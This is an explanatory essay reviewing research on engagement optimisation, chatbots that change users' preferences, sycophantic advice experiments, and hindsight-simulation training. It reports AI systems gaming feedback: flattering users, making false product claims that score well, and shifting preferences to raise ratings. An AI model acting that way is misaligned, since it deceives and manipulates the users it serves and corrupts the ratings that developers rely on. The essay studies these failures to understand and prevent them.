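The first part of each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the items the user looks at afterwards because system 1 keeps going. System 2 anticipates this, so if the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both values are zero.

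Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8, which gives the user five worthwhile items on average:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes, visits get longer and benefit the user less. The longest visits have no net benefit, and if the content becomes any more moreish, the user abruptly quits.

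But longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform instead improves its content so that q rises to 0.9, with no moreishness, the user again looks at ten items, and the benefit is 10. A platform that records only the length of visits cannot distinguish this case from the one where the benefit is zero, even if its operators want to help users.

Some moreishness can benefit the user, since content that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. If v̄ is 2 + p instead of 2 in the example, the user benefits most when p is about 0.55, consuming 6.2 items per visit for a benefit of 6.5. Maximising engagement would push p to about 0.9, where the user consumes 14.5 items per visit and gets no benefit.

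The model describes content platforms, but a chatbot's reply can also be moreish, such as when it ends by promising to reveal something in the next message. This might help explain why the Chai chatbot that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to visit at all, so a return visit is better evidence than a long session of what someone wants on reflection. But it shows only that the expected benefit of visiting is not negative. Real people also return out of habit, which the model leaves out because past use does not change what its user wants later.

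They also treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. That seems right for someone who regrets eating the whole bowl of crisps, but less obviously so for someone who stayed up chatting an hour longer than planned and is glad they did.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process to users whose preferences change. They add a variable θ (theta) for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The same reply can therefore score differently depending on θ, and someone has to decide which value to use.

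Suppose Ana shows a chatbot two chapters of her novel, one after the other. She wants honest criticism, which she scores at 2, and scores empty praise at −1. If the chatbot praises the first chapter, she gets used to praise. From then on she scores praise at 6 and criticism at −2. These numbers are invented, but they allow us to compare every possible plan:

| First and second reply | Judged by Ana's original preferences | Judged by her preferences at the time | Judged by the preferences praise gives her |
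|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism, criticism | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Criticism, praise | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Praise, criticism | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Praise, praise | −2 | 5 | 12 |

Criticising both chapters is the best plan by Ana's original preferences. If the chatbot instead learns from the rating she gives after each reply, the best plan is to praise both. Praising the first chapter loses a point, but it leads Ana to rate praise highly, so her rating of the second reply more than makes up for the loss.

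Ana's original and later preferences lead to different answers because each set is used to score both replies, including the one she receives when she holds the other set. The original Ana scores the second round of praise at −1, even though she would enjoy it by then, because she doesn't want to become someone who needs it. The later Ana is glad the chatbot stopped criticising her and wishes it had never started. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every state of mind the user could reach.

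A user's original preferences should perhaps not always take priority. Suppose the chatbot recommends books, and we replace "criticism" with "thrillers" and "praise" with "poetry". Ana dislikes the first poem, then discovers that she loves poetry. Many people would now favour her later preferences, even though the numbers are the same as before. We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics alone which change was an improvement.

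Sticking to people's original preferences can also trap them in those preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences once, then train it to satisfy them. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

A shorter planning horizon can reduce the incentive to change people. If the chatbot optimises only Ana's next rating, it criticises the first chapter, because criticism is rated 2 and praise −1. With a discount factor γ, praising both chapters is worth −1 + 6γ and criticising both is worth 2 + 2γ, so praise is worth more only if γ is above 0.75. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. A short horizon also would not protect Ana if she enjoyed the first compliment.

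Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an agent should aim for when preferences change. Each either encouraged influence that people might object to or made the agent so cautious that it often did nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

### Sycophantic advice tested on people

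Recent experiments have tested whether people give good ratings to advice that may harm them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the cases, members of a Reddit forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, and the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

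Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got replies that endorsed their behaviour and others got replies that disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower the first group scored on seven-point scales:

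| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the people who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. Many described the sycophantic models as objective or fair. Training on these ratings would therefore reward sycophancy, even if every participant rated sincerely.

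The live chat is closest to ordinary use, but nobody checked who had been at fault in these conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier preprint of the paper that they asked about ambiguous situations so that people's views could change. Some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

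*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, addressed this second problem by comparing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its studies, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about an interpersonal conflict. Those who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This suggests that disapproval accounted for part of the earlier effect. But the two results do not directly contradict each other, because blaming someone differs from refusing to apologise.

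Ibrahim and colleagues did find differences over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The sycophantic group had spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group had, and felt no less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family.

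The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where validation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect might be weaker in ordinary use. Even so, if people enjoyed each other's company less, that would not appear in their ratings of the chatbot. The sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did each week.

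In another study, 500 people tried all three styles and chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic style. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People's choices therefore depend partly on what they want from the conversation, and a single rating does not distinguish comfort from good advice.

### What changes over a month

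People's first reactions can also be a poor guide to what they will think later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

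In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had shrunk to four points. Over the month, people also became sadder at the end of their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. They found no benefit to people's psychological or social health.

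A developer who compared the versions on the first day would therefore overestimate how engaging people would find the friendlier ones after a month. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular, so adding warmth did not keep raising the ratings.

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned people to nine groups that used a chatbot for four weeks. Each group combined one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised less. Because every group used a chatbot, these changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

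Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But the researchers assigned the voices and topics, not the amount of use, so this result does not settle whether engagement is harmful. A bad month, for example, might make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

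People spent more time with the expressive voice than with text (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4), yet for the same amount of use, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent. This advantage faded with heavier use. The comparison is also uncertain, because the voice affected how long people talked, and adjusting for that time can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. The trial is a reason to watch heavy users closely, but it does not show that longer use of a design means the design is harmful.

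Repeated use can change people's attitudes to a chatbot, whatever its design. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the model remembered earlier conversations; for another, it had a summary of a survey they had filled in; for a third, it had no personal information. Changes in how close people felt to the model and how useful and competent they found it came mostly from repeated use, not personalisation. A developer without a comparison group could easily credit a new memory feature with a change that would have happened anyway. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, so its effects may not show up in ratings of the model.

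### The case for trusting users

Developers should still consider what users say, because users often know things that nobody else does, such as whether they wanted comfort or a plan, and how much a mistake bothered them. Paid callers to the Cambridge restaurant guide could tell that the system had done what they asked even when the objective check counted the call as a failure.

Any substitute for the user's judgement also depends on somebody's values. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of a Reddit community to decide who had behaved badly, and acknowledge that these may reflect the norms of a particular population. Kleinberg and colleagues rank what users want on reflection above what they want on impulse. The care robot's designers decided how much health someone should give up for a piece of candy. A company that overrides its customers' ratings for their own good makes the same kind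 of choice for millions of people, who may never learn of it.

The objection from paternalism is serious. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would go against her earlier instruction, which she gave because she expected to be tempted.

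Alice's case is easier to judge if we know why she changed her mind. She may have decided that one burger is fine, in which case the assistant has little reason to argue. But if the assistant has spent weeks soothing her worries about her health because she then gave it higher ratings, it is partly responsible for her new request. Respecting her autonomy would then mean doing what she says and also not training the assistant on a reward that it can raise by changing her mind.

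Ratings also catch failures. In April 2025, users noticed within days ChatGPT's flattery, which OpenAI's formal tests had missed. People do not accept advice blindly either. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

The wording of the feedback question also matters. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful, and their helpfulness judgements stayed stable all month. Asking whether a reply helped may therefore give a developer a better signal than asking whether people liked it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic conversations as more helpful.

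Developers can also build chatbots that respond to what people want without agreeing with everything they say. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, endorsement affected people's belief that they were right and their willingness to repair the relationship, but a warm tone had no significant effect on either. A chatbot could therefore comfort someone after an argument without telling them they were right.

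The case for relying on user feedback is strongest when users can check the result, as with a restaurant's phone number, and weaker when they know what they want but cannot tell whether they have got it. In the second case, developers can give users the missing facts and ask again, rather than replace the users' values with their own.

### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

Liang and colleagues propose training chatbots on feedback given after the consequences of a conversation have been simulated, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. Another language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television they bought lacks a feature they needed. The evaluator, usually also a language model, then judges the chatbot's service.

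In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s \mid m)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and U(s) is how good the customer's decision is in that state. The chatbot's message m affects the customer's belief b but not the simulator's probability P.

Suppose the customer needs 8K resolution. Buying the right television is worth 1 point, buying the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. A false claim by the chatbot makes the customer 90% sure that a television has 8K, so immediate feedback is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the simulator assigns a 20% probability to the television having 8K, hindsight feedback is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot instead says truthfully that no television in the shop has 8K, the customer leaves and both values are 0.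 The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest answer under immediate feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues stress that the simulator need not be perfect, because the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by making its claim more convincing. But accuracy still matters. If the simulator wrongly gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K, the false claim would earn 0.2 points and beat the honest answer.

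They trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. Immediate feedback raised simulated customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their decisions, while hindsight feedback raised both. The researchers then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. People rated the service after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then keep or return it.

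| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why the usual kind of feedback fails here. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one chatbot was leading many of them to the wrong product. The result also supports part of the case for trusting users. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings identified the better chatbot, even though their standards had not changed and nobody had to tell them what to value.

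However, the test suited the method because the requirements were assigned, the chatbots' answers were written in advance, and a table of product features made it possible to tell who had been misled. Advice about a marriage or a career can't be checked this way, and its consequences may take years to appear. A simulator would have to predict, for example, what would happen if someone apologised to their sister, and its predictions could contain the same biases as the advice.

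Hindsight also depends on what people get to see. Participants who bought nothing were told nothing more before their second rating, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. The measure of value also misses this harm, because it is 0 for anyone who buys nothing, even if a perfect product was available. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to discourage people in this way, and hindsight feedback might not have stopped it.

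Training on shopping alone also improved the models' results on some general tests. On one set of tests, the average score for avoiding made-up claims rose from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas training on immediate feedback lowered it slightly. A measure of sycophancy barely changed, falling from 0.685 to 0.667, so learning to describe products honestly does not seem to teach a model much about when to disagree with someone.

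The method also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. This is reasonable for someone who needs an 8K television, but not for Ana, whose preferences changed after the first compliment. If a developer asked her to rate both replies at the end, she would give the two rounds of praise 12 points.
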